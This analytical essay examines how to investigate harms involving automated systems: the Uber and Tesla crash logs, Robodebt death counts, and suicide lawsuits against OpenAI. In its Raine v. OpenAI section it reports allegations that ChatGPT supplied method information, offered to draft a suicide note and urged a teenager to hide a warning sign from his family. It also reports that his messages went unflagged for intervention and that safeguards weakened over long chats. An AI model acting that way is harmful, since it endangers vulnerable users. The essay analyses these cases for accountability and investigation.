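In 2016, computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB. More recent work has focused on the information such a body would need. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, proposes a method for analysing incidents involving systems that carry out tasks on their own. It divides possible causes into the system itself (such as its training data), its context (such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page) and its reasoning (such as a misread request). It recommends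 that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request.

This is probably the right place to start, because a board without records would mostly publish opinions. The method is closer to CAST than to a search for one cause, but its three categories centre on the agent. Investigators would also have to examine the managers, customers and regulators who decided how much to rely on the agent.

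Under Annex 13, Boeing could advise the investigators but did not write the report. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, will require the provider of a high-risk system to investigate a serious incident itself and cooperate with the authorities. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This protects some of the evidence, but the Act still gives the leading role to the company with the most to lose from the findings.

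An independent body also needs legal powers and protection from being disbanded. In 2022 the United States set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled partly on the NTSB but without the power to demand documents. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while it was investigating Chinese intrusions at telephone companies.

Aviation is an imperfect template in other ways. Plane crashes are rare and obvious, but AI systems may cause thousands of small harms that nobody connects, so a board would need rules for choosing cases. It would also need the exact version of the AI model involved, and companies often replace models within months. Existing investigators of transport or medical accidents could handle many cases if they had specialists in machine learning. A separate board would be most useful when the same model was involved in harms in several industries.

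### What a wartime inquiry lacks

The agencies' disagreement over flight 302 was narrow because they all had crash-resistant recorders to work from, a treaty that gave them access, and an aircraft design that airlines used all over the world. Because the design was shared, investigators could repeat the flight in a simulator, and dozens of governments had their own reason to demand answers.

At Minab, outsiders have none of these. The military that used Maven holds any log of what the system recommended and has withheld its own inquiry. No treaty gives Iran or the UN a right to attend that inquiry, comment on a draft or attach a dissent. The system is also secret, so outsiders can't rerun the recommendation. A war crimes investigation has to consider blame, so officers who might speak freely to a safety investigator have good reason to stay silent.

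Annex 13 works poorly when a military causes the crash. In January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Under the annex, Iran led the inquiry into its own forces. It sent the flight recorders to France after six months, and foreign experts attended the readout. But the recordings could not show why an air defence crew had fired, and Canada and Ukraine rejected Iran's account of human error as inadequate. In March 2026 ICAO adopted new standards to keep conflicts of interest from halting or compromising investigations (ICAO, 2026). These standards apply to aircraft accidents, so they would not cover a missile strike on a school.

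## Tempe and Key Largo, where a car's own record was the evidence

A trained model may leave no signature like that of MCAS, so investigators need a direct record of its output. Such records survive from two American car crashes, each of which killed one woman. An Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, and the company gave its logs to the NTSB. In Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019, a Tesla ran into a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon. Tesla received the most important data within moments of the crash, but her family's lawyers did not get it until October 2024.

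### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with an experimental system that steered, accelerated and braked on mapped routes. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At about 10 p.m. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified her and predicted her movement. "Static" in the table means that the software predicted the object would stay where it was.

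| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between static and along the next lane | None |
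| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | None recorded | Operator turns the wheel |

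The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. The part that chose the labels was almost certainly a trained model, though the NTSB does not describe how Uber built it. Two rules in the surrounding software made the labelling mistakes worse. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as something that had just appeared. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered them.

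Uber had programmed the one-second delay to avoid hard stops for false alarms. After the delay, the car would brake firmly only if that could still prevent a collision. Removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because the system could slow the car by at most 7 metres per second squared and had to build up to that rate over 1.4 seconds. At the recorded speeds, braking this way from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to only about 35. But 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 46 metres away and needed about 42 to stop within the same limits, so a correct prediction at that point could still have saved Herzberg.

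A camera inside the car filmed the operator looking down from six seconds until about one second before impact. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes, and a video service's records showed her account streaming a television show throughout the drive.

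### Why the formal cause was the operator

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The report includes the model's errors in its findings, as a limitation whose risk Uber had not managed, but not in the probable cause or contributing factors.

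The reasoning was that an experimental system is expected to fail, so safety depends on whatever is there to catch the failure. The operator was there to do that, and the NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. When police drove the same car towards the site on another night, the driver could see an officer with a bicycle from 637 feet away, a distance the car would have taken nearly ten seconds to cover on the night of the crash. Blaming the model could also have led people to think that a better classifier would make the tests safe, but the next version would have had its own faults.

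The operator's inattention therefore passes the but-for test, but so do at least two other factors.

| Alternative | Evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive operator | Police sight test and line-of-sight analysis | Crash avoided or less severe |
| Uber's software from September 2018 | Uber's simulation | Car recognises a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and brakes in time |
| Volvo's own emergency braking left on | Volvo's simulation of 20 versions of Herzberg's movement | No collision in 17, and an impact below 10 mph in the other three |

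The simulations are weaker evidence than the logs. Volvo's simulation assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and Uber's engineers had six months to study the crash before finishing the software that passed the test. Even so, the margins are large, and Uber had chosen to switch off Volvo's braking during tests.

The probable cause is correct but leaves out much of why Herzberg died. The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one in late 2017. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy through occasional video checks. If people in this job predictably stop watching, a different operator might have missed Herzberg too. The contributing factors cover much of this, but someone who read only the one-sentence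 cause would not learn that the software had failed to recognise a pedestrian.

### Tesla's missing snapshot

The Tesla's driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He had pressed the accelerator to go 62 mph, above Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. He then dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit the Tahoe. Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. Angulo survived with severe injuries.

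After a crash, a Tesla normally packs the relevant data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes how McGee's car did this immediately. Tesla's system confirmed receipt, and the car marked its copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician testified that he had never turned on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla later withdrew that account because the computer had transmitted data that day.

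The plaintiffs asked for the data in 2023. Tesla searched an index of its servers for the car's identification numbers, did not find them, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested turning on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' technical expert, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected because this could trigger an update that would overwrite the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead and within minutes found data marked for deletion, along with Tesla's confirmation that it had received the snapshot.

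The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida found in her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) that the snapshot had been on Tesla's servers all along, and that the company had been negligent but had not deliberately withheld it. She ordered Tesla to pay the costs of recovering the data but refused to punish it by deciding the case against it. One engineer's testimony is hard to reconcile with the finding that the snapshot was there all along, because it indicated that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the central copy. Perhaps that person removed only the index entry or one of several copies.

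Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* states that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Electrek appears to have confused this ruling with a finding from a separate wrongful death case before Judge Michael Robinson, which it had covered earlier.

Tesla's statement that it had no snapshot, like Central Command's "no indication" of AI in Iraq, was only as reliable as the search behind it. An investigator who gets such an answer should ask which servers and indexes the staff searched and whether the device still has a copy. The hacker says Tesla has tightened its controls so much that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today, so the second question may soon be less useful.

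### What the recovered data established

The hacker turned the snapshot into an annotated video, which the jury watched. In it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, a car covers 91 feet a second, so these detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs also claimed that radar data showed the car's sensors had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, or nearly four seconds before impact. McGee acknowledged that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds, if he had looked up.

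Tesla's lawyer argued that the video proved McGee had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that it proved the car had failed to warn him. Both arguments are sound, since one is about the driver and the other about the car. According to the court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), nobody disputed that the car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe but neither warned of them nor braked. A car braking hard from 62 mph needs roughly 145 feet to stop on a dry road, so braking at 170 feet might just have been enough. But the sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off emergency braking, and the plaintiffs' own engineer never firmly said that the brakes should have come on.

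The Tesla's models therefore seem to have identified the main obstacles, perhaps late, whereas Uber's had misidentified Herzberg. Most of the argument over the Key Largo crash was about the rules for warnings, braking and access to Autopilot, and what Tesla had led drivers to expect, so a finding against the company does not establish that a trained model made an error.

The logs of McGee's earlier trips may be the best evidence that Autopilot's design contributed. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disabled Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He had already received one on the final trip. After a strikeout, he could restore Autopilot by shifting into park and back into drive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that one expert argued a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called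 this speculative, but the judge let the jury hear it. The evidence that a car without Autopilot would have prevented the crash is weaker, because the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee could still have been distracted by his phone and crashed.

Pedal data can also show that a system had little control. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a driver in Texas overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way before his Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. McGee had pressed his pedal by no more than 20 per cent, and both sides agreed that Autopilot was still partly engaged. Without the pedal data, an investigator might have treated the two crashes as the same kind of failure.

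### What the jury's 33 per cent means

Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) reported that in August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent to blame. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury assigned McGee the other 67 per cent and awarded $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo. Tesla's share of that $129 million is about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the victims.

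These percentages divide responsibility between the parties so that a court can decide who pays. They do not mean that there was a one-in-three chance that Autopilot contributed, because the plaintiffs had to prove that it more likely than not did. They also do not mean that a better design would prevent a third of such crashes. If the crash needed both McGee's inattention and a flaw in the car, correcting either would have prevented it entirely. Unlike a jury's percentages, but-for shares can therefore add up to more than 100 per cent, as in the Gaza example.

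The NTSB's list for Tempe has no percentages because the agency does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. The list is meant to identify what to change, so it can include a state transport department that nobody has sued. A jury's percentages depend on which parties it is asked to consider. If the Key Largo jury had also assigned 10 per cent to whoever maintained the junction, Tesla's share might have fallen without any new evidence about the car.

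Juries also don't explain their verdicts. This one heard several theories about the car's design and warnings, and the 33 per cent figure does not show which it accepted. An engineer trying to prevent the next crash would learn more from the 23 strikeouts. The missing data may also have affected the verdict. Tesla (2025) argued in its request for a new trial that evidence about the data had prejudiced the jury, and a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a significant effect. If so, part of the award may reflect what Tesla did after the crash.

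Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of compensation, which would be about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The driver's 67 per cent share of responsibility does not settle whether the award was justified, since a company could behave very badly and still bear the smaller share. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending,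 and the court appears not to have ruled by early December.

### Records and replay

The record proposed for air strikes would work for any AI component if it also covered inputs and alerts. The two crashes provide examples of each entry.

| Record | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Uber's lidar, radar and camera data | Others can judge what the model had to work with |
| Model and software version | 2018.071.3pl in the Uber car | Identifies exactly what to rerun |
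| Outputs with times | "Bicycle" at 2.6 seconds before impact | Distinguishes a late output from a wrong one |
| Alerts | No sound from the Tesla about the Tahoe | Establishes what help the user had |
| User actions | The operator's gaze, McGee's pedal | Establishes who was in control and who was watching |

The records also need a common clock. In Tempe, the operator looked up about one second before impact and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, so the alert cannot have prompted her to look up. If the camera's clock had been off by a second, it could have looked as if the alert had prompted her.

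Uber gave the NTSB a playback, which displays the outputs that the software recorded at the time. In a replay, an investigator feeds the stored inputs into the same version of the model and checks whether it produces the same outputs. A replay would have been useful in Tempe because Uber's speed data matched Volvo's own recorders, but Volvo's equipment had no independent record of the labels.

Once a replay matches the log, the investigator can change one thing at a time. For example, Uber could have kept the old model's labels but stopped the software from discarding Herzberg's earlier positions. If the simulated car had then braked in time, that tracking rule would have been a but-for cause, and the crash could have been prevented without a better model. Uber's published test used newer software with several changes, so it is good evidence that better software could have prevented the crash,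 but it does not show which change mattered.

Replay requires the old model and the maps, settings and sometimes hardware it used. If the maker has kept only an updated version, investigators can test how that version would behave, but they can't establish from the test why the old one failed. Turning on a device that updates itself can also destroy evidence, as the hacker feared.

Even with the right software version, recorded inputs are useful only until the software behaves differently than it did in the crash. If the replayed car brakes four seconds before impact, Herzberg should be further from its cameras than she was in the recording. Investigators then have to simulate the scene and make assumptions about how she would have moved, which is why Volvo ran 20 versions of the simulation. Physical tests have the same weakness. When Tesla's expert tried to recreate the Key Largo crash,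 the plaintiffs objected that the conditions were not similar enough.

Some models also give different outputs for the same input, because they choose randomly among likely answers or because small differences in computation build up. An investigator should run the replay many times and report how often each result appears. If a harmful output appears in 30 of 1,000 runs, its rate is about 3 per cent. If it never appears, the rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, and the investigator should check that the version, settings and inputs match those used in the incident. If they do, a reliable log of the output is still better evidence of what happened than a failure to reproduce it.

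## Suicides after chatbot use and after Australia's Robodebt notices

In Tempe and Key Largo, nobody doubted that a car had killed the victim. When someone dies by suicide after receiving a demand from an automated system or talking to a chatbot for months, the software's link to the death is uncertain. Investigators therefore have to judge the cause of each death before they can include it in a toll. People have quoted tolls of both 2,030 and three for Australia's Robodebt scheme.

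### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. It had no AI component. Per Capita's *Distress amplification* (2023), a think tank's study of people who received the notices, calls it a simple expert system with predefined rules. An overview by the public inquiry into the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how it worked:

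1. A computer compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that the person had reported to the welfare agency, Centrelink.
2. If the two differed, the agency wrote to the person and demanded an explanation online.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or accepted the tax figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year.
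4. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid in any fortnight, the system recorded an overpayment and raised a debt.

Suppose a waiter earns $2,000 a fortnight for six months, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the next six. The waiter's wages for the year are $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The system would assume the waiter had earned $1,000 in each fortnight out of work and demand repayment of benefits that were correctly paid.

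The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. Officials found in 2014 that just over 95 per cent of debts estimated by averaging income differed from the amount calculated by hand, according to a summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people.

### What the figure of 2,030 measured

In 2018 Senator Rachel Siewert asked how many people had died after receiving letters from the Robodebt scheme, and was told that 2,030 had died between July 2016 and October 2018. McCutchan explains in *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths*, a fact-check for RMIT University, that these people had received an initial letter about a difference in their income, not necessarily a debt notice. The agency had sent 925,000 such letters. Of those who died, only 812 had received a debt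 notice, and the agency had classed 663 as vulnerable, for example because of homelessness or mental illness. It did not record how anyone had died.

The figure's meaning changed as people repeated it. In June 2020 Aly, a member of parliament, included 2,030 deaths "after receiving a robodebt notice" among figures she called the scheme's direct result (Aly, 2020, *Federal Parliament*). Nature Trail described all 2,030 deaths as suicides by vulnerable people in its headline, *Centrelink’s Robodebt computer scam (2016-2018) intimidated 2030 vulnerable Australians to suicide*, although the agency had classed only a third of those who died as vulnerable.

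### Deaths to expect without the scheme

Some people in any large group will die within two years. The expected number is

expected deaths = people × average years of follow-up × annual death rate

If the letters went out evenly over the 28 months, the count covered an average of 14 months after each letter. For 925,000 people, that adds up to about 1.08 million years. Roughly 200 in every 100,000 Australians aged 20 to 64 die each year, so about 2,160 recipients would have died if the scheme had harmed nobody.

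The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Average follow-up | 100 deaths per 100,000 a year | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 770 | 1,540 | 2,310 |
| 14 months | 1,080 | 2,160 | 3,240 |
| 18 months | 1,390 | 2,780 | 4,160 |

The agency began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, so the average follow-up may be longer than 14 months. Some people probably received more than one letter, so the group was probably smaller than 925,000. The right death rate is also uncertain, because many recipients were young but unemployed people die at higher rates than others of the same age. Roelfs and colleagues (2011) combined studies from several countries and estimated the difference at 63 per cent. Ordinary mortality would therefore produce about 2,030 deaths.

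The scheme may still have caused deaths. Even if the expected number were known exactly, chance alone could move the total number of deaths by about 90 in either direction, so 60 additional suicides would not stand out unless suicides were counted separately. Jane Pirkis, who directs a mental health centre at the University of Melbourne, told McCutchan that about 6,500 Australians had died by suicide in the same period. At that national rate, about 120 recipients would have died by suicide without the scheme, give or take 22. Another 60 would bring the count to 180, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

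Such a total would still need a fair comparison, because people on benefits already have a higher suicide rate. The agency sent the letters in batches, so researchers could match its records to the death register and compare people who had been sent a letter with similar people who had not yet been sent one. Pirkis knew of no statistical analysis of suicides caused by the scheme.

### The suicides the Royal Commission examined

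The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, looked at individual deaths instead. BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the commission found at least three known suicides resulting from the scheme and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". Two mothers gave evidence about their sons. The commission wrote only that the third death "appears to have resulted" from a letter sent in 2017.

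Jarrad Madgwick, 22, learned in 2019 that he owed just under $2,000 while he was applying for unemployment benefits. Riotact reported that his mother told the inquiry he was distressed and she could not calm him. According to her account on SBS News, he left the house about two and a half to three hours after the notice. The short interval and what he said about the debt are good evidence that the debt contributed to his death. His death is not among the 2,030 because that count stopped in October 2018.

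Rhys Cauzzo died in January 2017, aged 28. The department had known since September 2015 that he had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts. This history is a possible alternative explanation for his death, but it could also have made a debt more dangerous to him than to someone else. It may have taken both the illness and the debt to cause his death.

The department reviewed his case by checking whether staff had followed procedure. The minister, Alan Tudge, then told Cauzzo's mother that the department had handled the case "appropriately, professionally and sensitively", according to AAP's *minister officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*. Even if that had been true, it would not have established what caused his death, since staff can correctly follow a procedure that does harm. The commission called the review superficial and found that the reviewers should have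 noticed that his file lacked a warning about his vulnerability.

The commission did not estimate a total and doubted that anyone could reliably collect one. That is probably right for a list of named victims, because many people leave no explanation and some families never learn about a letter. But a statistical estimate of the additional deaths would not need to identify the victims. Per Capita's study can't provide that estimate because it did not measure deaths. It analysed statements from 877 recipients, nearly half of whom described significantly elevated stress.

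### Raine v. OpenAI

Chatbots do use AI, and they often leave a much better record than a debt letter does. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT on his phone and sued the company in San Francisco that August.

In their complaint, Adam's parents say he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about suicide. They say Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot 1,275 times. OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, but nobody intervened. The parents allege that the chatbot gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note. In one exchange, he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room for his family to find so that someone would stop him, and the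 chatbot urged him not to leave it out.

An amended complaint in October added that he had gone from dozens of chats a day in January to about 300 a day in April, and that the share with self-harm content had risen from 1.6 per cent to 17 per cent.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said the full chat history showed that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and had told it that people close to him ignored his pleas for help and that a change in medication made him feel worse. The company argued that he had broken its terms by using the service without a parent's consent and getting around its safeguards. It accused the family of quoting selectively and filed the transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's reading.

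The counts are weaker evidence than they look. A message urging someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide, so the count of 1,275 presumably includes many of the 100 or more referrals. The referrals do not excuse what the chatbot wrote between them. The rise in self-harm messages between January and April could mean the conversations made him worse, or he turned to the chatbot more as he got worse for other reasons.

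The exchange about leaving something for his family to find is more useful, because a different reply at that moment might have brought in another person. The result of the but-for test depends on which alternative the court considers. If the alternative is a phone with no chatbot, the court has to judge whether he would have talked to someone else or to nobody. If it is a chatbot that encouraged him to let his family know, the court has to judge whether he would have told them and how they would have responded. The second alternative is plausible, because OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

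### Lawsuits and running counts

Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI by 1 December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible, and no jury appears to have decided any of the cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight complaints against the company by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. The eight states used some of the same lawyers, and their complaints contain large identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations.

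Counting lawsuits or headlines can give the wrong number of suicides. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits on 16 October, only one of them over a death, that of a 15-year-old. The Lebanese boy in the Focal News report was also 15 and is probably the same person, so a count of headlines would include him twice. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) and CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* both report a mother suing over her daughter's suicide, and could also be about the same case. Not every death in these suits is a suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* concerns a woman whose parents say the chatbot planned a reduction in her anti-seizure medication.

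In November 2025 The New York Times reported nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of which ended in death. Volunteer editors list individual cases in Wikipedia's article *Deaths linked to chatbots*.

| Count | Rule for inclusion | Problem if used as a toll |
|---|---|---|
| 33 coordinated lawsuits | Someone sued OpenAI and the case joined the group | Includes people who survived, omits families who did not sue |
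| Three deaths in The New York Times | Reporters learned of a crisis during conversations with ChatGPT | Depends on whom the reporters found |
| Wikipedia's list | Someone has cited a chatbot as a direct or contributing factor | Requires an allegation, not a finding |

None of these counts is a minimum in Airwars' sense, because the cases in them have not passed a test of causation. The counts could also be far below the true number.

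### Suicides among hundreds of millions of users

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people a week.

The figure shows that many people in danger talk to the chatbot, but not that the chatbot put them in danger. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the share could change with the definition. Many of the same people may appear week after week, so multiplying by 52 would not give a reliable yearly total. The weekly figure is also hard to compare with a government survey in which about 1.4 per cent of American adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, because a yearly share should be higher than a weekly one. The figure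 also doesn't show what happened after the conversations, including how many people sought help.

The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 72,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year, or almost 200 a day, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Many would have used it in their last week, and some would have talked to it about how they felt.

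If the chatbot raised or lowered the risk by even 1 per cent, it would therefore add or prevent about 720 deaths a year. We can't tell from 33 lawsuits which of these happened, because they are compatible with both.

### The probability of causation

Epidemiologists describe the strength of such an effect by the relative risk, RR, which is the death rate among people exposed to something divided by the rate among comparable people who were not. If the exposure never prevents a death, the chance that it made the difference for a randomly chosen person among the exposed dead is

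probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

Suppose that 15 in every 100,000 heavy chatbot users die by suicide in a year, against 10 in every 100,000 similar people who do not use chatbots. The relative risk (RR) is 1.5. Of the 15 deaths, 10 would have happened anyway and 5 are additional, so the probability that any one of the 15 is additional is 5 in 15, or 33 per cent. (The 37.5 per cent for the injured warehouse workers came from the same formula, with an RR of 1.6.) The probability reaches 50 per cent at an RR of 2, so some American courts have asked for an RR above 2 as evidence that an exposure "more likely than not" caused an illness.

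The result can be misleading if heavy chatbot users and other people differ in their underlying risk of suicide. Suppose that chatbots have no effect, but that people at high risk are more likely to use them heavily. Suppose also that the yearly suicide rate is 200 per 100,000 for people at high risk and 6 per 100,000 for everyone else. If 6 per cent of heavy users and 2 per cent of other people are at high risk, the overall rates are about 17.6 per 100,000 for heavy users and 9.9 for other people. The RR is then 1.8 and the calculated probability of causation is 44 per cent, although the true probability is zero.

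The formula can also give too low an answer. If a chatbot led four people in a group to suicide and talked four others out of it, the number of deaths would not change. RR would be 1 and the formula would give zero, although the chatbot had caused four deaths.

Even a sound estimate is an average, so an investigator needs evidence about a particular person to say more about that person's death. A probability of 33 per cent might mean that the chatbot was decisive for a third of the dead and irrelevant to the rest. Researchers would give the same probability to someone who asked the chatbot for a recipe once a week and someone who talked to it about death for hours every night if they counted both as "users".

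### How investigators weigh one death

Medical examiners in the United States usually classify the manner of death as natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined, so a finding of suicide does not establish what led the person to suicide. Coroners in England and Wales can find that something contributed to a death. In 2022 a London coroner investigated the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a lot of material about self-harm on social media. He found that the material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way" and that she had been suffering from depression. This standard is easier to meet than the but-for test, because something can contribute more than minimally to a death that would have happened anyway.

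A psychological autopsy is a more systematic way to reconstruct a person's last months. Researchers interview relatives, friends and doctors, read medical records, messages and notes, and build a timeline of illness, losses, earlier suicide attempts and changes in behaviour. Edwin Shneidman and colleagues in Los Angeles developed the method in the 1950s to help a coroner decide whether ambiguous deaths were suicides.

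Researchers who want to identify causes add a comparison group by asking the same questions about living people of similar age and background, or about people who died in other ways. Without that comparison, a finding that 60 per cent of the dead had used a chatbot in their last month would mean little, because 60 per cent of their classmates might have used one too. Cavanagh and colleagues (2003) reviewed studies of this kind and found signs of a mental disorder in about 90 per cent of people who had died by suicide and 27 per cent of people in comparison groups. A history of mental illness is therefore common among people who die by suicide and does not rule out that software contributed.

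The method depends on what bereaved people remember. Hjelmeland and colleagues (2012) argued that relatives cannot reliably answer many of the questions needed for a diagnosis after death. Memories may also change after a family hears news reports about chatbots, and a lawsuit gives both sides a reason to emphasise some events over others. Chat logs help because nobody wrote them with a lawsuit in mind. Investigators can use them to check whether suicidal thoughts came before heavy use, whether the person withdrew from others afterwards, and how the person's plans changed after particular replies. But people sometimes test a chatbot or exaggerate, and logs leave out conversations away from the chatbot.

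### Research on chatbots and self-harm

The research from 2025 and 2026 covers the chatbots' replies and the users' mental health much better than deaths. McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions that clinicians rated most dangerous, but all three were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. The researchers asked each question separately, so the test would not have detected safeguards that weaken over a long conversation. The companies have since replaced those models.

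Perlis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 21,000 American adults and found that daily users of generative AI had roughly 30 per cent higher odds of at least moderate depression. The survey cannot establish whether using chatbots made people depressed or being depressed led them to use chatbots. Danish researchers led by the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, in some cases by worsening suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The true number could be much higher because doctors seldom ask about chatbots, but notes in patients' files also cannot establish that chatbots caused the harm.

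There is also some evidence of benefit. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, and 30 of them volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey covered only current users, so it could not have included anyone who had died.

Experiments avoid the problem that people choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot, but they have been far too small to measure suicides. Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks and measured loneliness and dependence. At the world's average suicide rate, a group of that size would average 0.007 suicides in four weeks.

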